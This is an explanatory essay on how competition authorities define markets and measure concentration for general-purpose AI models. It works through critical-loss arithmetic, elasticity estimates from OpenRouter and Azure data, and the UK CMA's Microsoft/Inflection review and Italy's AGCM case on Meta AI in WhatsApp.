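# Measuring Market Concentration and Power in General-Purpose AI Models

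## What is being sold, and why anyone measures concentration

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. Competition authorities are concerned with market power, which is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the level that competition would produce. They measure concentration because market power is hard to observe. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is trained on broad data and has many uses. Much of the literature calls these systems foundation models. The same model can draft contracts, correct computer code and answer medical questions. Some users pay by the word or by the month, while others use it for free.

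### How a model reaches its users

A firm that wants to build a model into its own software usually buys access through an API, which lets its program send text to the model over the internet and receive text back. The firm pays by the token, a word fragment that the model processes as a unit. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, dates this trade to June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model at $60 per million input tokens. Dozens of firms now sell tokens, at prices that differ by a factor of about 10,000, so a count of tokens combines products of very different value.

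Most individuals are more familiar with the chatbot, which is free within limits or available for a monthly subscription. A third way to sell a model is to build it into another product. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the industry, gives the example of Microsoft and Google, which have built their models into Microsoft Office, Gmail and Google's document editor. Someone who buys an office suite may never see a separate price for the AI in it.

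The last route is to download the model. A developer can publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behavior. Anyone may then run this open-weight model on their own machines, which brings the developer no revenue however heavily they use it. Meta released its Llama models this way, though the license terms did not cover companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Korinek and Vipra attribute the release to Meta's position at the time. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not reduce its sales, and its first Llama was too weak to compete as a paid product.

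The mix of these routes varies by developer. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, all of it from metered use and subscriptions. Metered use is much the larger part. It brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, against $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the draft of that filing.

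Each route involves up to three kinds of firm, including the developer, which trains the model, and the host, which runs it for customers on its own or rented computers. The host may be a different company from the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all offer Anthropic's Claude through their clouds. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, the sale correctly counts as Anthropic's in a table of developers and as Amazon's in a table of hosts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* cites a Reuters calculation that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that passed through them in 2025. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell models that compete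 with Claude.

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't need to deal with the companies that host it, and several hosts can sell the same model, though their services are not quite identical. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured identical models at different hosts and found differences in price, speed, reliability and answer quality. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but higher prices did not predict better answers.

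The third kind of firm, the gateway, passes customers' requests on to many developers' models. Researchers use OpenRouter most, because it publishes rankings of models by tokens. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes how a programmer can reach hundreds of models through its one standard interface. The gateway can choose between hosts of the same model by price or speed, and it can switch to a second model if the first fails. Its counts cover many developers, unlike any single developer's accounts, but include only the traffic that its own customers send.

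### Why the industry might narrow to a few firms

Korinek and Vipra's argument starts from costs. Training a model is expensive, and the developer pays for it before serving anyone. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power alone used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost, and answering one more request then costs very little. If training costs F, serving a unit of output costs c, and the firm sells q units, its average cost per unit is F/q + c. This average falls as q grows, which economists call an economy of scale.

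Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each million tokens costs $2. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens over the model's life has an average cost of $12 per million. A rival that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $3. The larger developer can profitably charge $5 per million, a price at which the smaller one could not recover its training costs, even if its model were equally good.

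Generality adds an economy of scope, meaning that one firm can serve several uses more cheaply than several specialized firms could. The same model can check code and plan holidays, so the developer pays for training only once. If both effects are strong enough, the result is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply everyone at lower cost than two or more firms could.

Whether the industry is moving that way depends on whether the market or the cost of competing in it grows faster. Suppose that over one generation of models, customers together pay M more than the cost of serving them, and each developer must spend F to take part. At most M/F developers can then break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for the leading models had grown about threefold a year. If F triples each year while M only doubles, the maximum number of developers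 falls by a third each year; if M quadruples, it rises by a third. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs push the industry towards natural monopoly while a growing market pushes against it, and they decline to predict which will grow faster.

The first version of their paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers, and the revised paper retreated to describing fierce competition with a risk of concentration later. Developers have continued to enter the market since. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April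 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

This is a fair reply to the 2023 claim, but it weakens the 2024 one less. Korinek and Vipra observe that search engines and social networks also went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or two survivors in each field. A market can therefore have many entrants whether it is going to consolidate or stay open. The optimists' case is stronger for models than for social networks in one respect, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing when a friend joins. But people are slow to change a service they are used to.

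A better sign would be whether developers recover their costs, though the record is short. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly fifteen times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure only quadrupled, according to Rijo. But of the quarters the company disclosed, that was the only one with an operating profit, and the first half of the year still ended in an operating loss of $693 million. If one of the most successful developers has only just reached an operating profit, many of the 47 are presumably relying on investors' money.

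Korinek and Vipra add a mechanism that has no close parallel in older industries. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the developer with the best internal model should build the next one faster. Its lead may then widen, provided that further progress does not get harder too quickly. A developer can gain this advantage without selling the model.

### How competition law turns sales into a judgment

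Competition authorities began watching the industry early, partly because they felt they had acted late on the last generation of digital platforms. In July 2024 the heads of the European, British and American authorities described three risks in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). A few firms might control the chips, data and expertise that developers need. Companies already powerful in digital markets might extend that power into AI, and they might use partnerships or investments to neutralize rivals without buying them.

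An authority usually assesses a firm's market power in a fixed sequence. It first defines the relevant market, which is the set of products and places within which customers can switch readily enough to restrain a seller. The standard tool is the hypothetical monopolist test, in which the authority considers whether a sole seller of those products could profitably raise their price by about 5%. The authority then calculates each firm's share of that market, most often by dividing the firm's sales by total sales. It may combine the shares into one number, usually the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and it compares the share or the index with a threshold set by a statute, a guideline or earlier cases. Finally, it judges market power, also considering whether new firms could enter within months or customers are large enough to bargain, since either can make a high share misleading.

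The sequence is indirect because nobody can observe what a model would cost under perfect competition and subtract that from the actual price. The share of a well-defined market stands in for that comparison. An error in the first step, defining the market, carries through all the others, however careful the later arithmetic. Take a developer with $4 billion of sales. If the market is metered access to models and is worth $10 billion, the developer has 40% of it. If the market also includes office software with AI features and is worth $50 billion, the same developer has 8%.

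Two branches of law use concentration measures for different purposes. In merger control, the authority compares current concentration with the level expected after a proposed merger and asks whether the deal would appreciably weaken competition. If so, it can seek to block the deal or accept it on conditions. The authority needs a transaction to review, but AI companies have found arrangements that are hard to classify as one. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff and agreed to pay Inflection $650 million for a license. Korinek and Vipra call this kind of deal an acquisition by proxy.

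Dominance law, which Americans call monopolization law, applies to firms that are already powerful, however they became so. Both the European Union and the United States allow a firm to become dominant by making a better product, but they forbid certain conduct by a dominant firm, such as tying one product to another or binding customers to exclusive contracts to shut out rivals. Measurement helps determine whether these restrictions apply to a firm. A firm with a small market share may often lawfully do the same things, because its customers can leave.

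### Two kinds of power

All of this helps determine whether a firm has market power, the ability to raise its price or let its quality slip without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. People who worry about AI safety want to know whether a firm has safety-relevant power, the ability to use AI to do serious harm or impose terms on others without anyone being able to stop it. A firm can have either kind of power without the other.

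A hypothetical developer, Alder, sells an ordinary model through a metered interface and has 3% of a market with five larger firms. When it raises its price by 5%, its customers move to a competitor the same week. An authority that went through the whole sequence would correctly find no market power. But in its own data centers, Alder also runs a much stronger model that it has never released. This model finds security flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use, and no other developer's model can find or repair them. Alder could use the flaws to break into these systems, or tell a power company about them on whatever terms it liked. Merger control doesn't apply because Alder hasn't bought another company, and dominance law doesn't apply because its market share is only 3%.

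A firm can also have market power without being dangerous. For example, a firm with 90% of the sales of AI scheduling software for dentists could raise its price by 20% without endangering anyone.

Korinek and Vipra give some support for treating market concentration as a rough guide to AI firms' social and political power. They expect that if AI systems come to do most intellectual work, the leading firms in a concentrated market would gain such power as well as profits, so competition policy would also limit that power. But the same paper describes a conflict between competition and safety. Publishing a model's weights is excellent for competition but may be unacceptable if the model is dangerous. Close rivalry can also tempt developers to skimp on safety work to stay ahead. A low concentration index is therefore a good sign for prices, but it may accompany greater safety risks, depending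 on the danger being considered.

The two questions are closest on the issue of access. One competition risk the OECD lists is that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected customers, which is also one way a firm could impose terms through AI. Dominance law can apply to some refusals to supply, but the authority must first show that the firm dominates a market. Nobody has ever bought a model like Alder's, so the authority has no sales from which to calculate a market share.

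## Drawing the market around a model with many uses

The market for a general-purpose model is hard to define because customers use the model for different purposes. A programmer and a translation agency may use the same model, but if its price rose, each would look for a different replacement. Some replacements, such as older software or a human translator, aren't AI models. Authorities use the hypothetical monopolist test to decide which replacements belong in the market.

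### How the test works

The standard American account of the hypothetical monopolist test is the Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. The authority starts with a narrow group of products, such as one developer's models for writing code, and imagines that a single profit-maximizing firm is their only present and future seller. It then considers whether this firm would raise the price of at least one product in the group by a small but significant amount, usually 5%, and keep it there, assuming the price and quality of everything outside the group stay constant. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow. The authority adds the closest substitute, perhaps a second developer's coding models, and repeats the exercise until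 the increase would be profitable.

When defining the market, the authority looks only at what customers would do. Suppose a company sells a model for medical notes and could retrain it within a month to write code. The authority leaves that model out of a market for coding models and considers the possible entry later, when it calculates shares or judges market power.

More than one market can pass the test. A group of products that passes will usually still pass when more products are added, so the test rules out markets that are too narrow but not ones that are too broad. The guidelines give the example of a merger to monopoly in all the world's food, which would reduce competition in food, baked goods, cookies and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies. Each of these could be a valid market.

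American authorities may also define a market without the hypothetical monopolist test, using direct evidence that two firms compete or practical signs such as distinct customers, distinct prices and specialized sellers. Shapiro (2024) warns in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines* that demoting the test in this way may weaken merger enforcement. Jonathan Jacobson, a lawyer who traces the test through the guidelines since 1982, thinks the 2023 version gave up a valuable consistency. The FTC's chairman, Ferguson (2025), told staff in *Merger Guidelines* that the 2023 version would remain in effect. The looser approach has some appeal for AI models because the numbers the test requires are hard to get.

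### How many sales the monopolist can afford to lose

A price increase earns more from each customer who stays and loses the profit on each one who leaves. The critical loss is the fraction of sales at which the two effects cancel out. Suppose the price is $1 and the margin, the part left after the cost of serving one more unit, is m. If the price rises by a fraction t, the margin on each unit becomes t + m. A firm that loses a fraction L of its sales then sees its profit go from m to (1 − L)(t + m). Setting the two equal gives

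L = t/(t + m).

For a 5% price increase and a 60% margin, the critical loss is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. With a 90% margin it is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, because the firm loses more profit on each lost sale.

The authority compares this figure with the loss it expects. The expected loss depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities just above one for models that businesses buy by the token. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 5% price increase reduces sales by about 5.5%. The increase is therefore profitable at a 60% margin but not at a 90% margin, and the threshold is about 86%.

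Nobody outside the firm knows which side of that line a particular model falls on. Company accounts, where they are public, average over all models and types of customer, but the test requires the margin on the next sale of one product. The line's position also depends on how the loss is calculated. If the elasticity stays at 1.1 throughout the price increase, the loss is 5.2% rather than 5.5%, which moves the dividing line to about 91%.

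Since software usually has high margins, a software company's lawyers might argue that its critical loss is tiny, so almost any loss of customers shows that the market is broader. The Department of Justice answers that a firm can normally sustain high margins only if its customers are not very sensitive to price, so the expected loss is small too.

A firm that maximizes its current profit sets its margin at one divided by its elasticity, so a 60% margin implies an elasticity of about 1.67. If the firm alone raised its price by 5%, it would lose 8.3% of its sales. Some of those customers would switch to other products in the group, which the hypothetical monopolist also owns. When all the firms in the group are alike, the increase is profitable for the monopolist if the group recaptures more than 7.7% of the lost sales, the same figure as the critical loss. The group would therefore be wide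 enough to count as a market if eight of every hundred customers leaving one developer went to another developer in the group, or six of every hundred at a 90% margin.

This is a strong argument for narrow markets, but it assumes that developers already set prices to maximize current profit. A developer that keeps prices low to win customers it can profit from later may have both a modest margin and very loyal customers.

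### What the elasticity measures

Demirer and colleagues collected prices and token counts from the public pages of the gateway OpenRouter, whose usage figures they consider reliable from January 2025. They also obtained data from Microsoft on how much each firm buying models through its Azure cloud used them each day between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter covers nearly every model on the market, but its customers are disproportionately startups, and programming recently made up almost half of its tokens. Azure has more established firms as customers, but OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used there during the study. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

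Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, so a simple comparison of prices and sales makes customers look indifferent to price. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's traffic, compared models this way and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If that were the true elasticity, almost any single model would count as its own market under the test.

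Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing different hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day, so model quality could not explain the difference in sales. Their elasticity estimate rose from 0.55, with no allowance for differences between models, to 1.11 in the preferred version, which also allowed for lasting differences between hosts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a 5% price increase could reduce sales by anywhere from 3.4% to 7.7%. The upper end is the critical loss at a 60% margin, so the estimate can't settle the question even if the margin is known.

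A more basic problem with using this number in the test is that it measures how customers respond when one host raises its price while others keep selling the same model. At a 60% margin, it would make each host of an open-weight model a separate market, even though some of these models have more than twenty hosts. A single owner of all the hosts would lose fewer customers by raising prices, because customers couldn't switch to another host. The elasticity for the whole market should therefore be substantially smaller, according to the study.

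A lasting increase would push the loss in the other direction. A firm that has tested its software with one host won't rebuild it because of a one-day price rise, but it may do so if the higher price is still there in six months. Slow switching probably explains part of the 1.11 elasticity, because a profit-maximizing host that faced it permanently would earn a 90% margin. That is hard to believe when hosts sell an identical model and new ones can enter easily. OpenRouter also chooses hosts automatically, so some of the measured response comes from its software rather than from customers.

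The open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic gives some idea of how much can change over time. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, at the same benchmark score. Yet in December 2025 they had only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens. Research by Nagle and Yue, described by MIT Sloan, estimated that users who could have switched to open models with better scores would have saved more than 70%. By mid-2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that open-weight models had 69% of tokens. New models and new customers must account for part of this shift, but none of it would have shown up in a study of daily price changes.

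The estimate also leaves out closed models, the products of most interest to an authority. These models usually stay at their launch price, and different hosts charge almost exactly the same for them, generally because the developer's contracts require it. With so little variation, their prices can't be used to estimate how customers respond to a price change. An authority investigating OpenAI or Anthropic would instead need internal documents, customer surveys or an experiment in which the developer varied its prices.

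### Where customers go when a new model appears

Demirer and colleagues also studied substitution without relying on prices, by tracking use of popular models for 20 days before and after a new one came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model grew, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet similarly replaced much of its predecessor's use a few months later, though many customers stayed with the older model.

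Other launches drew little use away from existing models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, appeared to add new use instead. So did xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which gained a large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week of its release in August 2025. Customers of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, kept using it as before.

The Sonnet results show that models with similar benchmark scores may not be close substitutes, but they don't establish that Anthropic's models form a market of their own. A customer's move to a better Sonnet at the same price doesn't show where that customer would go if every Sonnet cost 5% more. The results could also have other explanations, since a large app could join OpenRouter in the same week as a launch, and 20 days is a short time for a business to change suppliers.

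Differences between uses support the same conclusion. No model led in all twelve of OpenRouter's request categories. Google's models led in just over half of them in late 2025, while programmers had preferred Anthropic's until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Programming requests went to models with an average score of 0.51 on a composite benchmark index, and translation requests went to models averaging 0.32. Much of the demand is for models well below the frontier, so a cheap model can be a serious competitor for some uses but not others.

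Many business customers could switch more easily if they already used several models. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's paper on competition in AI, describes businesses using several providers at once, probably because they remember being locked in to earlier technology. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But for most of those firms, one model accounted for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the firms were mainly experimenting with the others.

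Neither observation shows how far customers would move in response to a price increase. A firm that has tried a second model knows how well it works and may be able to switch in an afternoon, even if that model handles just 2% of its requests today. But customers using two models on Azure during this period were often using two from OpenAI, which would not help them leave OpenAI.

### When today's price is the wrong place to start

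An authority can't apply the price version of the test to a free chatbot, because raising a price of zero by five percent leaves it at zero. The guidelines allow the authority to consider other ways of worsening the terms, such as lower quality or poorer service. For example, the hypothetical monopolist might halve the number of free messages or move free users to a weaker model.

The same formula works if the authority can estimate, in money, both the profit from a free user and the saving from a weaker model. Suppose advertising and later subscriptions bring in $1 a month more per free user than it costs to serve that user. If a weaker model saves five cents per user a month, the monopolist can lose up to 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, of its users before the change becomes unprofitable.

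The hypothetical monopolist test lacks a way to tell how large a decline in quality corresponds to a 5% increase in price. Benchmark scores don't provide one, because a gain from 20 to 21 points may be worth more or less to a customer than a gain from 60 to 61. The formula also fails if free users cost more than they bring in. The monopolist would then profit from driving them away, so a single chatbot would pass the test as a market of its own.

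Paid services also need the quality version of the test. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of open-weight models differed less in list price than in speed, delay and the length of text they accepted. A host with market power could let its service slow down without changing its list prices.

When a model has a price, that price may already be above the competitive level. Suppose competition would bring the price of a model down to $4 per million tokens, but its developer charges $10. The developer stopped at $10 because any further increase would have made too many customers hire people or do without. An authority that starts from $10 will find that raising the price another 5% would be unprofitable. It will then include human labor in the market, which makes the developer's share look harmless. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after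 a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court placed cellophane in the same market as other flexible wrappings.

When an authority suspects that a firm is dominant, the guidelines let it start from the price a more competitive market would produce. This fixes the logic, but the authority then has to know the competitive price, which is close to what it hoped to learn from the exercise. It can't use the cost of serving one more request as that price, because that cost leaves out training.

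Authorities are also prone to the reverse error with AI developers, since many developers spend investors' money to attract customers. xAI, for example, subsidized Grok Code Fast 1 and made it free on a coding app called Roo Code. If a service is priced at half of what it would be in a settled market, few customers will leave over a 5% increase, and the authority will draw the market too narrowly. In the extreme case, a $20 subscription costs $25 to serve, a margin of −25%. Every lost subscriber then raises profit, so a market with one product again passes the test.

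Falling prices create another difficulty. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. At that average pace, prices fall by 5% in about five days. A developer that holds its price constant for a year may therefore be charging far more than competition would allow. The guidelines permit an authority to compare the monopolist's price with the price the authority expects in the future, but this requires forecasting the next generation of models.

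The price per token may not be the price that matters. Developers charge separately for the tokens a customer sends and the output tokens a model produces, and output tokens typically cost three times as much. Models that reason before answering also produce tokens that the customer pays for but doesn't need. Suppose one model charges $10 per million output tokens and finishes a task in 1,000 of them, while another charges $4 but takes 4,000. The task costs 1 cent on the first model and 1.6 cents on the second. If an update makes the second model produce 10% more output tokens, its customers pay 10% more for the same work, even though the price per token hasn't changed.

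An authority would therefore do better to test an increase in the cost of a finished task. The elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimate relates use to the price of tokens sent, so it doesn't measure how use responds to the cost of a task. When a model is sold inside another product, the authority can sometimes infer its price. If an office suite costs $30 a month with AI features and $22 without them, the implied price of the AI is $8. A 5% increase in that price would be 40 cents, rather than the $1.50 calculated from the full $30.

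### Four ways to handle many uses

The simplest choice is one market for all general-purpose models, whatever customers do with them. This requires only that a sole owner of every model could profitably raise prices by 5%, which seems likely because coders and translators alike would have to pay the increase or stop using AI models. For chatbot subscriptions, the guidelines' treatment of one-stop shops also supports a single market. Supermarkets can form a market even if bakeries compete with them for bread, because shoppers value buying everything in one place. Someone who uses one chatbot for code, letters and recipes has a similar reason to stay with it.

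Totals for the broad market hide concentration within individual uses. OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 was much more concentrated within most uses than overall. On the standard concentration index, where a monopoly scores 10,000, translation approached 8,000 and programming was between 3,000 and 5,000. A model developer could have nearly all of the translation business and still look small in a market that is half programming.

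An authority can instead define a market for each use. It then has to show that customers with that use would not turn to anything outside the group in sufficient numbers. Coding is a good candidate because it has its own products, specialized sellers and customers who know exactly what they are buying, which are all practical signs of a market. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate that GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, totaling more than 70%. The authority still has to decide whether the market consists of the tools or the models inside them. Cursor built its product largely on Anthropic's models, so measuring shares by tool attributes to Cursor some sales that depend on Anthropic.

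Translation is a weaker candidate for a separate market. Most general-purpose models can translate, so a market for translation models would include nearly all the products in the broad market, plus dedicated translation software. The authority would count only the sales for translation. Translation customers' choices on OpenRouter are highly concentrated, but many other models could have done the job. A high share of such a market would therefore be weak evidence of power over price.

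A cluster market groups products that aren't substitutes for one another, purely for convenience. The guidelines give the example of hospital care. A hip operation can't replace treatment for a heart attack, but if the same hospitals compete on similar terms for both, the authority can analyze them together. Competitive conditions must be reasonably similar across the cluster. Coding and translation don't meet this requirement, because programmers use more capable models and move quickly to new versions, and different developers have led the two fields. Translation and trivia questions might belong together, since both go mostly to weaker and cheaper models. The authority would have to check each addition, which makes the approach less convenient.

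The last option is a market for targeted customers, which can be as small as one buyer. The seller must be able to offer those customers different terms, and the customers must be unable to avoid those terms by buying through someone else. A developer that negotiates with a coding company knows the company's business and how much it depends on the model. The developer may also compete with the company, as Anthropic began to do with Cursor when it launched Claude Code. xAI's free offer on Roo Code shows that developers can set a special price for coders, though that price favored the customers.

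Whether coders could get around a special price depends on the contract. A customer facing worse terms from the developer might buy the same model through a cloud or a gateway, unless the developer controls the terms there too. Targeting translators looks difficult. A small translation agency pays the same listed price per token as everyone else, and the developer would have to detect translation in its requests to charge it more. The agency could also switch to an open-weight model. If every customer can choose from the same price list, the guidelines favor dividing the market by product. An authority might then separate the most capable models from the cheap ones, which would put many coders and translators in different markets even though the division isn't based on how they use the models.

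### The argument over narrow markets

The legal case for narrow markets is that, under the guidelines, a small group of products can be a market even if it faces significant competition from outside, provided that the loss of competition within the group would do harm. An authority could therefore treat coding models as a market even if some coders would hire another programmer instead, as long as too few would do so to make a 5% price increase unprofitable. The separate leaders in different uses, the large price gap between open and closed models, and the launches that took no customers from rivals suggest that many buyers don't regard models as interchangeable.

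The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) took the other side in comments to the Department of Justice, arguing that "AI" covers many products and that authorities are too ready to treat them as competing only with each other. Language models compete with human translators, writers and customer-service staff, and AI tools for data analysis compete with human analysts and ordinary statistics. An AI spell-checker may belong in the same market as one without AI. ICLE adds that shares in a young industry can change quickly, as they have among the leading models. If an authority defines the market too early, it may block investments and partnerships that would have increased competition, which ICLE considers a greater danger than acting too late.

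ICLE calls itself nonpartisan, but the large technology companies have an obvious interest in its conclusion, since a broader market gives each of them a smaller share. ICLE doesn't disclose its donors. According to InfluenceWatch, tax filings show $100,000 in 2022 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and larger sums from foundations, including $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), which lists the groups its American policy team gives the most to, includes an "International Policy Network (IPN)". This is presumably ICLE, which is the trading name of the International Policy Network US, because the London organization called the International Policy Network closed in 2011.

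Human translators and models may compete for the same work, but a 5% increase in a model's price hardly affects which one a customer chooses. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 17 cents per million tokens sent for translation in late 2025, so a 5% increase would add less than a cent. A million tokens is around 750,000 English words, and a human translator charging just one cent a word would charge $7,500 to translate them. Nobody would hire that translator because of the increase, since customers who choose a human are paying for accuracy or for someone to take responsibility.

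ICLE's argument is stronger for conventional software, which can be as cheap as a model, and for changes in quality. If a monopolist let its translations deteriorate, some customers might well go back to human translators. ICLE is also right that a single market for "AI" would be of little use, since it would combine chips, chatbots and self-driving cars. But that is a reason to define markets separately for each use, and the market for coding may be narrow.

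Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, starts with the earlier question of whether downloading a model and buying it as a hosted service belong in the same market. A bank with its own data center can choose between them, but for a small firm without suitable computers, a free download is no substitute. Thomas, whose article appeared in a journal issue prepared with ICLE, accepts that the data will often be too incomplete to calculate shares for the whole market. In that case, Thomas argues, defining the market, measuring shares and judging power merge into a single analysis of how firms compete, and recommends that the authority survey customers about where they would go if a particular model became worse or more expensive.

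## Markets that authorities and courts have drawn for AI

The hypothetical monopolist test has played little visible part in the AI cases so far. Authorities have mostly separated products by what people use them for, without committing to the resulting market definitions. The only market boundary a court has set is for an older market, general search engines, and it excluded AI chatbots.

### Microsoft and Inflection

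After Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide first whether it could review the deal, and then whether the deal would weaken competition. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) groups AI products differently for each question.

One way the CMA can gain the power to review a merger is by showing that the two businesses together supply at least 25% of a type of good or service in the UK, and that the merger adds to that share. The goods or services don't have to form an economic market, and the CMA has wide discretion over how to define and measure them. In the Microsoft/Inflection case, it chose AI chatbots and counted UK visits to their websites in February 2024. ChatGPT had 60–70% of the visits to the 14 chatbots in the data, while Microsoft's Copilot and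 Inflection's Pi each had less than 5%. The CMA put the combined share of Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection at 60–70%.

The CMA reached that figure by counting OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, as Microsoft's, because it considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment allowed Microsoft to influence OpenAI's policy materially. Copilot and Pi would have had at most 10% of visits without ChatGPT, and the CMA would have had to describe the products differently to reach 25%. At the time, it was still investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and had taken no view on whether the partnership was a merger it could review.

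The CMA considered whether chatbots and foundation models, its term for general-purpose models, belonged in one market, and the evidence suggested that they belonged in two. To turn a model into a chatbot, a company usually has to gather examples, train the model further on them, add safeguards and have people evaluate its answers. Consumers are unlikely to do any of this, so for them a foundation model alone is not a substitute for a chatbot.

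The CMA also distinguished consumer chatbots from those built for businesses. Some people use a free chatbot at work, but the CMA considered this different from buying one developed for an organization's specific needs. It didn't settle whether to divide models the same way, since developers sell them mainly to businesses. It treated both markets as global because suppliers generally offered the same products worldwide, except in some countries, such as those under American embargoes.

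The CMA left the definition of these markets open because it found that the deal raised no concerns under any plausible definition. It added that markets for differentiated products often have no clear boundary. The constraint from other products ranges from strong to weak, so a firm outside the market may still constrain the merging firm, and firms inside the market may do so to very different degrees.

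Microsoft objected that a market for chatbots would be artificial, because most generative AI applications have a chat interface and assistants have many different uses. The list of 14, which Microsoft compiled at the CMA's request on what it called an ad hoc basis, lends this some support, since someone who wanted help with a tax form would not see everything on it as interchangeable. Besides ChatGPT and Gemini, it includes Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, Character.ai, where users talk to invented characters, and NovelAI, which helps people write fiction.

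The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal without a full investigation. The deal added less than five percentage points to a share that was already above 60%. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, and its visits barely grew in early 2024 while many rivals' visits rose. It stood out for what Inflection called emotional intelligence, but competitors didn't consider this much of a threat, and the CMA thought they could copy it if consumers came to value it. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage. No potential customer that had looked at its model named a feature that made it more attractive than established suppliers' models.

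The CMA accepted web visits as a reasonable proxy when deciding whether it could review the deal, although they don't count people who use an app. When it assessed competition, it used the same data only for a rough idea of Pi's size and growth, and relied more on internal documents and rivals' views.

### Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. That July the Italian competition authority, AGCM (2025), opened a case over possible tying. Because tying requires two products, the authority had to show that WhatsApp and Meta AI were separate.

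The AGCM concluded that there were two markets, one for consumer communication apps and one for AI services that answer general questions, which it also called chatbots or AI assistants. It relied on what people need and on how the services work. People use WhatsApp to communicate and Meta AI to get answers to questions. WhatsApp is built to handle many connections at once and encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, while Meta AI runs on a language model, Llama 4. Meta had also made the assistant available on a separate website.

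Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, defined a market despite the absence of a price. It followed the European Commission's 2024 guidance on market definition and explained that a free product can belong to a market, which the authority identifies from other evidence, including the product's functions and intended use, past or hypothetical switching, and obstacles to switching such as the difficulty of moving one's data.

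The AGCM had to settle whether AI assistants and messaging apps are in separate markets, and its reasoning that they are is convincing, since hardly anyone whose messaging app got worse would talk to a chatbot instead of their friends. But it didn't examine whether a search engine, a coding tool or the assistant in an office suite competes with Meta AI, and it wrote that the definition of the AI markets could be left open for the time being.

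The AGCM's evidence on the two markets was also very uneven. For messaging, it cited figures showing that about 90% of Italians used WhatsApp each month, compared with just under 48% for Messenger, which Meta also owns, and 47% for Telegram. These figures show a large lead, but they are not market shares, because many people use several apps and the figures add up to about 185%. The AGCM concluded that Meta had well over half of the market and was dominant.

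For chatbots, the AGCM cited a survey of 1,300 American adults in which 31% had used Meta AI and the same proportion had used ChatGPT. The survey ended in September 2024, six months before Meta AI appeared in Italian users' WhatsApp. It therefore gives almost no information about competition between assistants in Italy.

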